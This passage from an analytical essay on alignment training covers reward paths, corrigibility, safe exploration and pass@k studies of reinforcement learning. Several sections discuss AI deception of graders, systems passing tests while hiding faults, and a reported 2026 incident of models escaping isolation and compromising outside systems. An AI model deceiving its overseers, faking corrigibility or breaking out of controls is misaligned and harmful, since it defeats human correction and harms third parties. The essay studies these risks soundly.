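The formula for the blend does not involve the reward, so the same path works for every reward function. Zeng and colleagues call this stronger property equiconnectedness. They use it to study an adversary who tampers with the reward, but it is also relevant to whether intermediate policies are acceptable.

Suppose the flatterer's developers train for frankness and never measure civility, which an outside observer could score for each response. If the starting model averages 0.95 on civility and some frank policy averages 0.99, every policy on the path between them averages at least 0.95. This holds even if the developers don't know that anyone has a standard for civility. It also holds for any other hidden standard that is an average of scores for individual states and actions, as long as the policies at both ends meet it. Some standards of acceptability,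 however, are not averages.

Of the three arguments, this one is the most relevant to the worry about unacceptable intermediate policies. Where it applies, at least one path to a good policy avoids a bad average, so any obstacle would have to lie in the standard, in what the network can represent, or in the path that training takes.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The theorem requires that, under any policy, the system can get from every state to every other and does not fall into a fixed cycle. Every state then has a positive long-run frequency, so blending the policies never requires dividing by zero. A language model can fail this condition if the state is the text so far, because a policy that never writes French never reaches a French sentence. The condition is easily met if the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Users' prompts then arrive with the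 same frequencies whatever the policy does, so the weights cancel and the path becomes a simple mixture of the old and new policies, as in Kakade and Langford's scheme.

Zeng and colleagues extend both results to policies computed by neural networks, where the path runs through the network's weights. The first layer must have at least twice as many units as there are states, and each later layer must be narrower than the one before, down to one output per action. They acknowledge that such networks are impractical when there are many states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, each a separate state. Treating whole responses as actions doesn't help, because the last layer would then need one output for every possible response. The theorem also excludes some common activation functions, the operations a network applies between layers. It covers leaky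 ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, but not plain ReLU, which sets them to zero. No language model in use meets these conditions, so for real models the result is an encouraging analogy.

The policy must also observe the whole state. Zeng and colleagues note that in a standard control engineering problem, the sets of good solutions are connected when the controller observes the whole state but not when it observes only part of it. They leave open whether the same is true in their setting. An assistant judging a business plan observes only part of the state, since it does not see the founder's savings or how the founder will take bad news.

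Even where every condition holds and a path exists, training may not follow it. The path in the proof is a mixture that includes the good policy, so constructing it requires having that policy from the start. Zeng and colleagues also distinguish connectedness from the property that gradient training needs, that it can come to rest only at a best policy. One of their examples is a function shaped like a volcano. The ground above any given height is connected, since it is either a ring or a disc, but the slope is zero at the centre of the crater, so a climber who followed the slope from exactly there would never move. For policies stored as tables, other researchers had already proved that every such resting point is a best policy, but their proof did not establish how long training takes to reach one.

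The path of repeated resets can also differ sharply from the path in the theorem. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses are contemptuous, one in a million is frank and kind, and the rest are flattering. Graders give flattery 0, contempt 0.5 because it at least contains criticism, and kind frankness 1. With a β of 1 and a reset after every round, the reset formula makes 83% of responses contemptuous after 14 rounds and 99.7% frank and kind after 30. The trained reward rises in every round. A mixture of the first and last policies would never be contemptuous more than 1% of the time.

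### A basin in which errors shrink

Resets and connected sets concern what training does to a policy, but the policy may also take part in its own correction, as Paul Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control of it. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible, because even a system that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly knows that the overseer would want it to know them better. When it helps to build a successor, it will therefore try to make one that matches those preferences better than it does.

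Corrigibility would then be a broad basin of attraction, meaning a region of starting points from which a process moves towards the same end. Christiano contrasts walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes push a small misstep back, with walking along a balance beam. Without this kind of correction, errors can accumulate in small-step training. If each round adds one unit of error in the same direction, a hundred rounds add a hundred units. But if each round also removes a fifth of the existing error, the total levels off at five. Training then succeeds only if a system with five units of error is still willing to help.

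Christiano's argument concerns a system that defers because it acts on its overseer's current preferences, including the preference to be able to correct the system. He thinks these preferences are fairly easy to predict, because an AI does not need a detailed model of people to know that they object to being misled. A system might instead defer because it has its own version of people's long-term values and sees deference as a good way to promote them. Christiano expects a slight difference between its values and theirs to turn such a system into an adversary, since it would gain by preventing people from correcting it.

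He presents this as informal and simplified, and grants that some small changes to a system would surely take it out of the basin. Developers must build systems whose likely errors stay inside the basin.

The main criticism is that a system may look corrigible only under the conditions in which people can test it. Christiano attributes a version of this criticism to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea of corrigibility for AI. A system trained on examples might defer to people while it is less capable than they are, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the principle behind that deference. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for them to formalize and check.

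Christiano replies that this objection assumes the system would hold corrigibility as an explicit principle that it could re-examine. He expects that supervising the steps of a system's reasoning during training will build corrigibility into the way it reasons. He also expects systems to get better at predicting the overseer's objections as they become more capable. But he concedes that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations and isn't adequate protection against such failures by itself.

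*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later essay, develops the criticism with the example of a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. Testing soon exposes leaks and drag, but not what a storm will do to the hull after ten years at sea. To predict that, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Similarly, developers can correct the faults an AI system shows now, but the system will later have more influence, more experience and more time to examine its own aims. Even if it sincerely wants to help, it may be no better than its developers at predicting how those changes will affect it.

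The essay doubts that it would help much to make the change slowly, testing and correcting along the way, as someone who trusts small steps might propose. By the time the important faults appear, the system may be able to recognize a test and pass it. Training on examples of a fault can also remove the evidence while leaving the cause in place. The essay accepts that such work improves the odds somewhat, but judges this route "near guaranteed to fail". It bases that estimate on imagined ways a system could pass every test and later go wrong, and acknowledges that this method could overstate the risk.

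Neither side measures how wide the basin is or how often a system leaves it as its capabilities grow. The flatterer may be outside the basin even before its capabilities grow, because Christiano's argument depends on a system telling its overseers what is wrong with it, and this model has learned to say what people like to hear.

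## The view that some good policies lie beyond unacceptable ones

In the example of repeated resets, the flatterer was mostly contemptuous for many rounds before it became frank and kind, although its trained reward rose in every round. Developers who refused to run a contemptuous model would have stopped training halfway. Another route in that case would have kept the model acceptable throughout. On the third view, some good policies have no such route, so developers who insist on an acceptable model at every point will never reach them.

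### Reachable policies and obstructions

Christiano gave this idea a general form in 2016, while looking for ways to turn a weak AI system into a stronger one. In his scheme, a person answers questions within a time limit, with the help of many copies of a policy A and any other tools. The combination behaves as a new policy, which he calls the amplification of A. Each step is an amplification of this kind rather than a gradient update. In his example, A cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but it can report that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. The person asks A for each figure and compares them.

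Christiano counts one policy as at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation they think might arise. Policy C is then reachable from policy A if there is a chain of policies from A to C in which each one is no better than the amplification of the one before it.

An obstruction divides all the policies into a low group and a high group, such that amplifying a policy from the low group never gives one as good as any in the high group. If the starting policy A is in the low group, no chain of any length leads to the high group, because some step would have to cross the division. Conversely, if some policy is unreachable from A, an obstruction exists, with everything reachable from A in the low group and the rest in the high group. No step can cross from low to high, because its end point would then be reachable from A. An obstruction can therefore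 prove that a policy is unreachable, which failed training runs cannot do because a longer run might have succeeded.

In an artificial example from Christiano, a person's brain stores a random yes-or-no answer for every possible string of bits, and the only way to learn an answer is to read the whole string to that person at one bit per second. An amplification that lasts N seconds cannot obtain the answer for a string longer than N bits, and neither can any number of further amplifications.

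The same definitions apply to alignment training if a permitted step is an update within the trust region that leads from one acceptable policy to another. An obstruction then separates the acceptable policies into groups that no permitted step connects. Whether one exists depends on both the size of the steps and the standard for acceptability. For example, a method that moves 0.02 nats at a time cannot cross a gap of half a nat between two groups of acceptable policies, but a method that can move a whole nat might, if it has some way to find the acceptable policies on the other side.

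### What safe exploration can find

Robots and medical devices sometimes have to learn without making a single dangerous attempt, which researchers call safe exploration. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) shows which good options such a learner can find. One of its applications is choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where the doctor wants the most helpful setting but must never cause pain.

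Their algorithm, SafeOpt, assumes that each setting has one unknown score and is safe if that score is at or above a threshold. It also needs at least one setting known to be safe at the start, and a limit on how quickly the score can change from one setting to a similar one. If a tested setting scores well above the threshold, its near neighbours must be safe as well, because the score cannot fall far enough between them. Testing those neighbours may then establish that others are safe. In symbols, a tested setting x′ certifies another setting x if

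score(x′) − ε − L × distance(x′, x) ≥ threshold,

where ε is the remaining error in the measured score and L is the largest possible change in score per unit of distance. The safely reachable set contains everything that this rule certifies when the learner applies it over and over from the starting settings.

Suppose a device has 12 settings in a row, with true scores of 21, 12, 5, 0, −3, −4, −3, 0, 5, 12, 21 and 32. A negative score means pain, L is 11, and measurements are exact. The doctor knows only that setting 1 is safe. Its score of 21 certifies setting 2, since 21 − 11 = 10, but not setting 3, since 21 − 22 is negative. Setting 2 scores 12, which is just enough to certify setting 3. Setting 3 scores 5, which is too low to certify setting 4, so the search ends. The doctor chooses setting 1 and never tries setting 12, which is safe and has the highest score.

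Setting 4 is also safe, with a score of exactly 0, but the rule fails to certify it. The safely reachable set can therefore be smaller than the connected safe region around the start. Larger certified steps would not prevent the failure, because a certified step never passes over a painful setting. A score of 100, for example, would certify settings up to nine places away, but also every setting in between.

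Sui and colleagues conclude that no safe algorithm can be expected to find the best setting overall, so they compare SafeOpt with the best setting that can be reached safely. At each trial, SafeOpt looks at the settings already certified safe that might be the best or might help certify new ones, and tests the one whose value is most uncertain. They prove that, with high probability, it tests only safe settings and comes within ε of the best safely reachable setting after a limited number of trials.

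A learner can do better if it knows more about the shape of the score. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt fails when the safe region around the best option is separate from the starting region, and offers an algorithm that avoids this problem with stronger assumptions about the starting measurements. Those assumptions are easiest to meet when the safety constraint has a simple form, such as a linear or polynomial function. In the example, the first three scores fall by 9 and then by 7. If the doctor knows that the score is a quadratic function of the setting, each change must be 2 higher than the last, so three safe tests reveal all 12 scores and the doctor can switch directly to setting 12. Nobody has a comparably simple formula for how a language model's manners depend on its weights.

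More recent work extends safe exploration from single settings to whole policies. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) consider a drone or racing car that learns how it responds to its controls while moving. Their algorithm keeps every model of the machine's behaviour that fits the data so far, and carries out only plans that would be safe under all of them. As data accumulate, fewer models fit, so more plans qualify. But they note that the truly safe policies generally form a disconnected set, and that a learner which runs only safe policies cannot be expected to discover the parts disconnected from where it starts. Their guarantee covers the policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous safe path.

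In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) restrict their guarantee in the same way. They tested their algorithm on a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. Starting from a policy learned from recorded drives, the car improved while staying within the safety limit throughout. The experiment shows that safe exploration can work on real hardware, but it did not test whether a better policy existed in a separate region.

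A good policy might lie beyond unacceptable ones. Suppose the car knows a safe route to the left of the tyres, but the route to the right is faster. If training gradually shifts the steering from left to right, at some point the car drives into the tyres. The policies in both papers choose a single action in each state, which excludes the random blends that Zeng, Doan and Romberg's theorem relies on to show that good policies are connected. A car that picked a side at random before each run would never hit the tyres, but it would already need a safe policy for each side.

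The strictness of the standard also matters. Vignola and colleagues require a policy's expected cost to stay below the limit by some margin, and illustrate how a smaller margin can join regions that a larger one separates. Suppose the least contemptuous path from flattery to frankness still passes through a policy that is contemptuous 1.5% of the time. A 2% limit allows this path, but a 1% limit blocks it, even if the policies at both ends easily meet either limit.

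*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) explains why a search of this kind eventually stops. A larger safe zone supplies more data, which improves the learner's model of its surroundings and lets the learner certify a larger zone. The search ends when the zone and the model can no longer improve each other. The paper also proves that the zone can grow only if data from inside it are informative about what lies outside, which requires assuming that similar actions have similar effects.

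These results rest on known limits to how quickly consequences can change. Developers of language models have no such known limits to rely on, and they rarely certify a policy before running it. If they did hold every intermediate policy to a strict standard, they would face the doctor's problem, since further testing of settings 1 to 3 would not reveal that setting 12 exists. To get further, a learner must either know more at the start or briefly leave the certified region. A later method, GoSafe, does the latter with a safe policy ready to take over.

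### A bad phase that the reward creates

A model can pass through a bad phase even when the good policies are connected. This is clearer in the reset example if graders double the rewards, to 0 for flattery (response A), 1 for contempt (B) and 2 for kind frankness (C). The model starts out giving A 99% of the time, B 1% of the time and C one time in a million. Only B is unacceptable.

As before, training multiplies each probability by exp(s × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here s is 1/β with a fixed reference model, and n/β after n rounds with the reference model reset each round.

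| s | A (flattery) | B (contempt) | C (kind frankness) | Average trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.005% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 64.3% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 0.36 |
| 6.9 | 8.3% | 83.4% | 8.3% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.7% | 54.9% | 44.5% | 1.44 |
| 12 | 0.004% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 1.94 |
| 14 | under 0.001% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 1.99 |

The average reward starts near 0.01, so contempt (B), with a reward of 1, is far above average. B's share grows until the average reaches 1, at s ≈ 6.9, and then shrinks. C's reward is twice B's, but B starts out 10,000 times as common, so C does not overtake it until s ≈ 9.2. B falls back to its original 1% only at s ≈ 13.8.

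In this example, a moderate penalty gives a worse model than either a strong or a weak one. With a fixed reference model and a β of 0.5, the best policy is contemptuous about 7% of the time. When β is 1/7 (about 0.14), it is contemptuous 83% of the time, and extra updates do not help. When β is 1/14 (about 0.07), the rate falls to 0.8%. A developer who loosened a strong penalty slightly would see the model get much worse, and might sensibly decide never to loosen it again.

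Here too, a direct mixture avoids the bad phase. If a share t of responses comes from a policy that always gives C and the rest come from the starting model, the rate of contempt is 0.01 × (1 − t), which falls from the first step. The trained reward rises along the whole path. Training takes the worse path because of a fault in the reward, since graders gave a point to a response that nobody wanted.

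If graders scored contempt 0, the same as flattery, contempt would never exceed 1% of responses. Kind frankness would reach half of all responses at s ≈ 6.9 and 99.8% at s = 10, sooner than before. In general, the average reward never falls along this path, so a response never gains probability if its reward is no higher than the starting model's average. Developers can therefore prevent a bad phase of this kind by scoring unacceptable responses no higher than that starting average.

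Taking the reward away from contempt may be hard in practice, because graders can mistake contempt for candour and reward it without realising their error. The formula also ignores the fact that responses share weights. Writing contemptuous criticism might teach a model to find the weaknesses in a business plan, a skill that a kind and frank adviser also needs. If so, taking the reward away from contempt could delay the point at which the model becomes both kind and frank.

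### A bad phase that no reward for single responses can remove

Some standards apply to several responses together. Suppose many copies of a model work on shared files, and all of them write dates with the day first. The developers want to change to dates with the month first. Either convention works if everyone uses it, but if two copies differ, one of them writes "03/04" for 3 April and the other reads it as 4 March. When each copy independently uses the new convention with probability t, two copies agree with probability

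t² + (1 − t)².

Agreement is certain when t is 0. It drops to 82% when t is 0.1 and to 50% when t is 0.5, then rises back toward 100% as t approaches 1. If the developers require agreement at least 90% of the time, every policy with t between about 5% and 95% fails. This leaves two separate groups of acceptable policies, and no method whose steps are shorter than the gap between them can get from one to the other.

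A better reward for single responses can speed up the change by strongly favouring the new convention, but it cannot prevent the drop in agreement. Agreement at any moment depends only on t, and a gradual change from 0 to 1 has to pass through one half. A reward for agreement would make the change harder to start. While most copies still use the old convention, a copy that uses the new one usually fails to match its partner, so training pushes it back to the old one.

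Making the new convention more valuable reduces the dip without removing it. If agreement on the old convention is worth 1, agreement on the new one is worth v, and a mismatch is worth nothing, the average value is

v × t² + (1 − t)².

The value is lowest at t = 1 / (1 + v), where it equals v / (1 + v). If the new convention is twice as good, the value falls to two-thirds on the way. If it is ten times as good, the value still falls to about 0.91, below where it started.

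The connectedness theorem does not cover this case, because its scores are averages over single actions and agreement depends on pairs of actions. The same arithmetic applies to equal treatment of founders with the same plan. A model that is frank half the time, independently for each founder, treats two of them differently half the time. The path of mixtures that kept contempt below 1% in the A, B and C example would therefore fail a test of equal treatment for most of its length.

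The dip arises because the copies choose independently. If every copy follows the date format specified in its project's instructions, developers can convert one project at a time, and the copies working on each project always agree. Developers could also train a new version of the model separately and replace all the copies at once. That version would still pass through t = 0.5 during training, but no shared file would depend on it at the time.

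### Whether policies met only in training must be acceptable

If a bad policy does no harm while it exists only in training, developers can pass through it and release what comes after. Yang and colleagues make this distinction for physical machines. They define safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, but they note that a machine learning in an accurate simulator does not need safe exploration, because its failures there harm nobody. The flatterer's contemptuous phase would likewise do little damage if only paid graders and simulated founders read the insults. If developers exempt such policies from the standard, many obstructions disappear, including the one between the two date conventions.

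Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI ruin* that training alone cannot align very powerful systems, because the dangers they eventually meet differ too much from anything in their training. A later revision of the essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, gives the reasoning relevant to the exemption. Developers correct a system through training by running it, seeing what its outputs do, and adjusting its weights. If its outputs can kill or deceive the people scoring them, this procedure breaks down at the first serious failure. Developers must therefore train the system while it is too weak to do harm even if badly aligned, and then depend on its good behaviour carrying over once it is capable enough to be dangerous.

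According to the essay, isolating the system would probably not be enough. People have to look at its outputs to train it, and a system much more intelligent than they are could probably influence them through those outputs alone.

On Yudkowsky's argument, developers must avoid an intermediate policy if running it could destroy their ability to correct it. Bad behaviour alone does not meet this condition, since graders can read the flatterer's insults, score them down and continue training. A model that behaves politely might still meet the condition.

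MIRI's essay adds that some faults may first appear at the dangerous level, such as a system changing its visible behaviour to look aligned. If that fault is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first show up after it does. The essay offers this as a guess, without supporting measurements. It does not claim that alignment is impossible, and expects that people with unlimited retries would find working methods within a hundred years.

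The reply to this argument starts from the fact that gradient steps are small. If a model's abilities change continuously as its weights change, a skilled manipulator must have been preceded by a clumsy one that fooled careless graders but was caught by careful ones. Developers can then see the fault while it is still weak and penalize it in training.

Suppose a successful deception earns 1 point more than an honest answer, and a detected one earns 9 points less. Deception then raises the average score only if graders catch fewer than one attempt in ten. A clumsy deceiver caught half the time scores 4 points below an honest model on average, so training pushes it back towards honesty. Here, the barrier of bad intermediate policies between an honest model and a competent deceiver helps the developers. An honest, helpful model might still be reachable by a path with no such barrier.

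The reply depends on developers deliberately building careful graders and penalties for manipulation. Continuity is also a weaker protection than it seems, because an ability can grow continuously but so steeply that a few updates take it from harmless to dangerous, and because a model with a memory can learn a great deal between updates.

The most serious difficulty is that an ability can grow without showing up in bad behaviour. A model could learn persuasion by explaining science to confused readers, and learn how its training works from ordinary technical tasks. If it was already pursuing reward for its own sake, it might consider deception at each stage and decide against it because graders would probably notice. Its ability to deceive would improve gradually, but its first actual deception could already be competent. Developers would see no clumsy early attempts, so they might miss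 the problem unless they could detect that the model was considering deception and rejecting it only because of the risk. This scenario assumes that training has already taught the model to pursue reward for its own sake, which the reply's supporters can reasonably dispute.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026 the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk. The fault appeared in a form that people survived and could study, which is consistent with the reply. But the models did damage at another company even though they were running only in an internal test.

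*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI would stop giving its most advanced models internet access during training, after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes isolated computing environments the main safeguard during research. If the isolation holds, a training run can pass through policies that would be unacceptable on an open network. Isolation does not protect the final model from any lasting effects a bad phase has on its weights.

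OpenAI has also proposed a standard for intermediate policies. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Under a strict version of that rule, developers would have to halt a run if they could not show that the current model was safe, even if further training would have fixed the problem.

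## Does training produce behaviour the starting model almost never shows?

If the starting model determines what training can reach, reinforcement learning should mostly make a model succeed more often at tasks it could already do. But if enough small steps can reach any good policy, a long training run should also teach the model to solve problems that the starting model had almost no chance of solving. Since 2025, researchers have tested these predictions, mostly on mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check thousands of answers with little compute.

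### Pass@k

Most of the tests use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. For a success rate of p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula that gave the chance of finding a rare behaviour by search. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@128 of 72%. Because p is not known exactly, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n responses, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the share of all possible sets of k of those responses that include a correct one. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark score is the average over its problems.

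Pass@k helps distinguish training that makes a model more reliable from training that lets it solve new problems. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Average accuracy has risen from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the starting model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first. If training had instead taught the model to solve a problem the starting model could not, the trained model should stay ahead even at large k.

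### The starting models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one benchmark, Minerva, the largest starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in code and visual reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

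*The Invisible Leash* compares the models on individual questions. On most benchmarks, Wu and colleagues sampled each model thousands of times per question. They then counted the questions that both models solved at least once and those that only one solved.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model solves | Only the starting model solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion weights | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
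| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of this turnover is luck. If both models solve a question once in n attempts on average, a test with n samples from each has a 23% chance of counting it as gained and the same chance of counting it as lost. Luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses is more informative than either count.

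ProRL matters most to the optimistic view because its training was long and included periodic reference resets. Its developers argue that such training lets a model solve problems that the starting model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. On three puzzle tasks, including colouring a graph with 20 points, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at the largest number of samples they tried. On another graph-colouring task, it answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% against the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024. The comparison cannot show what the resets contributed, because ProRL combines them with a KL penalty and changes to clipping and sampling.

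Reasoning models also write at length, and a model that runs out of tokens before answering gets no credit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models, and separated gains due to finishing in time from gains in accuracy among finished answers. At ProRL v2's training limit of about 8,000 tokens, its whole improvement on physics came from finishing in time. Across all 20 models, solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any test set. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up when he resampled or read the answers. However, most of these models had trained on mathematics, so the physics results are weaker evidence about problems like those they trained on.

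### New successes after hundreds of failures

Other experiments start from tasks that the model fails every time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colour pattern on a tape. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. On one family of these problems, a model with 4 billion weights never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts per problem.

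Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs failed, so Sun and colleagues used a reward with two stages. At first the model earned partial credit for each test case its program passed. Progress soon stalled, with almost no program fully correct. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100% across the whole problem family.

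A developer who looked only at the first 400 of those updates would probably have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The warm-up made learning possible, since the same model with the same final reward failed without it. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from before it had produced a complete solution. In separate tests, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. These models could apply what they learned to harder versions of the task and to new combinations of familiar skills, but rarely to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

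Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, also used partial credit, to train models to find their way through pictures of mazes. Their main starting model solved no maze of five or more steps in 512 attempts, and extending this to 1,024 gave the same result. After training on mazes of up to five steps, the model solved some with six or seven steps but none with eight or more.

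The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because each step has only four possible moves. A program that chose five moves at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right path, and would solve about 39% of five-step mazes within 512 attempts. The starting model did worse than that, which shows that it had a strong wrong habit. Training might correct that habit without teaching the model much about mazes. The longer mazes are better evidence, since random moves would solve only about 3% of seven-step mazes in as many attempts.

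Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, checked every step of each solution to guard against guessing. They trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings of symbols by known rules, then gave it problems whose ordinary solution was too long for its token limit. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts by merging several legal steps into one valid shortcut.

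A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. There were 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, and the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one shortcut that training had never required. This is the best evidence so far that training can build a procedure from parts, but the starting model already knew the parts, and the token limit ruled out its usual way of combining them. Pretraining also mattered, since small models that had rarely seen several shortening steps in a row during pretraining did not reliably develop the shortcuts.

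### Gains that an average can conceal

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) suggests how both sets of results could be right. The researchers trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights and tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the average pass@256 fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that such losses occur on problems that the starting model solves only occasionally.

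Ordinary training draws eight responses per problem. If even one is correct, the model could almost certainly already solve that problem within 256 attempts, so training on it cannot raise pass@256 by much. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no correct response among the eight, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks.

When the algorithm compares each response with the group's average, a group of equal failures provides no training signal. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1. Training made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for all other answers, including any correct ones.

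A refined version of their method, which favours problems with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. On the larger OlympiadBench, it matched the starting model at 78.5%, while a standard algorithm fell to 68.7%. So a fall in average pass@k does not show that training added nothing. The gains are small, though, and come from one training set and one size of model.

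### The two-stage account

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into an early and a late stage. The pattern resembles the flatterer's contemptuous phase, in which a response with a middling reward became more likely first because it was more common than the best one. Suppose the middling response is the stock list of "concerns". In the early stage, the list becomes more likely, while frank responses stay about as likely as before or become less so. In the late stage, nearly every response is the list, so any frank response sampled has an above-average reward, and training starts to replace the list with frank responses.

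Yao and colleagues derive the expected change in the internal score of one option, which simplifies to

learning rate × probability of the option × (its advantage − the average advantage),

where the advantage measures how good the sampled option was. The middle factor is important. With repeated resets and exact optimization, every round multiplies the odds of a good response by the same amount, however rare it is. In this formula, the push on an option shrinks along with its probability, because training seldom samples it. If there are only two options, the time a rare one needs to become common grows roughly as 1/p, whereas with ideal resets the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

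On this account, longer training should help, but the evidence is mixed. The game-playing model of Sun and colleagues improved late and suddenly, and the shortcuts in the symbol task overtook ordinary steps only after about 12,500 updates. Chen and colleagues, however, found that new successes peaked early while lost ones kept increasing. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wu and colleagues also saw coverage of two benchmarks rise partway through training, then end below its starting level. Long training helps only if the model keeps producing the better response. The formula also treats each option separately, whereas a real model's options share weights.

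### What a zero or a high score can show

Language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, so zero successes in 512 attempts usually means only that success is rare. For a single problem, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.6%, or one in 170. Training draws far more samples than most tests do. The table below compares a 512-sample test with a 100,000-sample training run, assuming a fixed success rate.

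| Success rate | Chance that 512 samples show no success | Expected successes in 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1 |

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to perform two simple operations on five-digit strings separately, then tested them on problems that combined both. None succeeded in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48% on average. This was possible because, according to its logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 separate training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeded about once in 21,000 samples, the original test of 9,600 samples would usually include no successes.

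High scores can overstate a model's ability, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1,024 of 64% and a pass@8,192 of 99.97%. Wu and colleagues report 93.3% for a starting model and 83.3% for its trained version on AIME 2024 at 8,192 attempts. That gap alone is weak evidence about reasoning, since a model that varies its wrong answers more will hit the right number more often. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the same objection to large values of k in general, and *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice tests for this reason.

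Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. Their results on code are also hard to attribute to luck, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. Guessing therefore weakens some of the evidence for the starting-model view but does not account for all of it.

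### Counting successes before training

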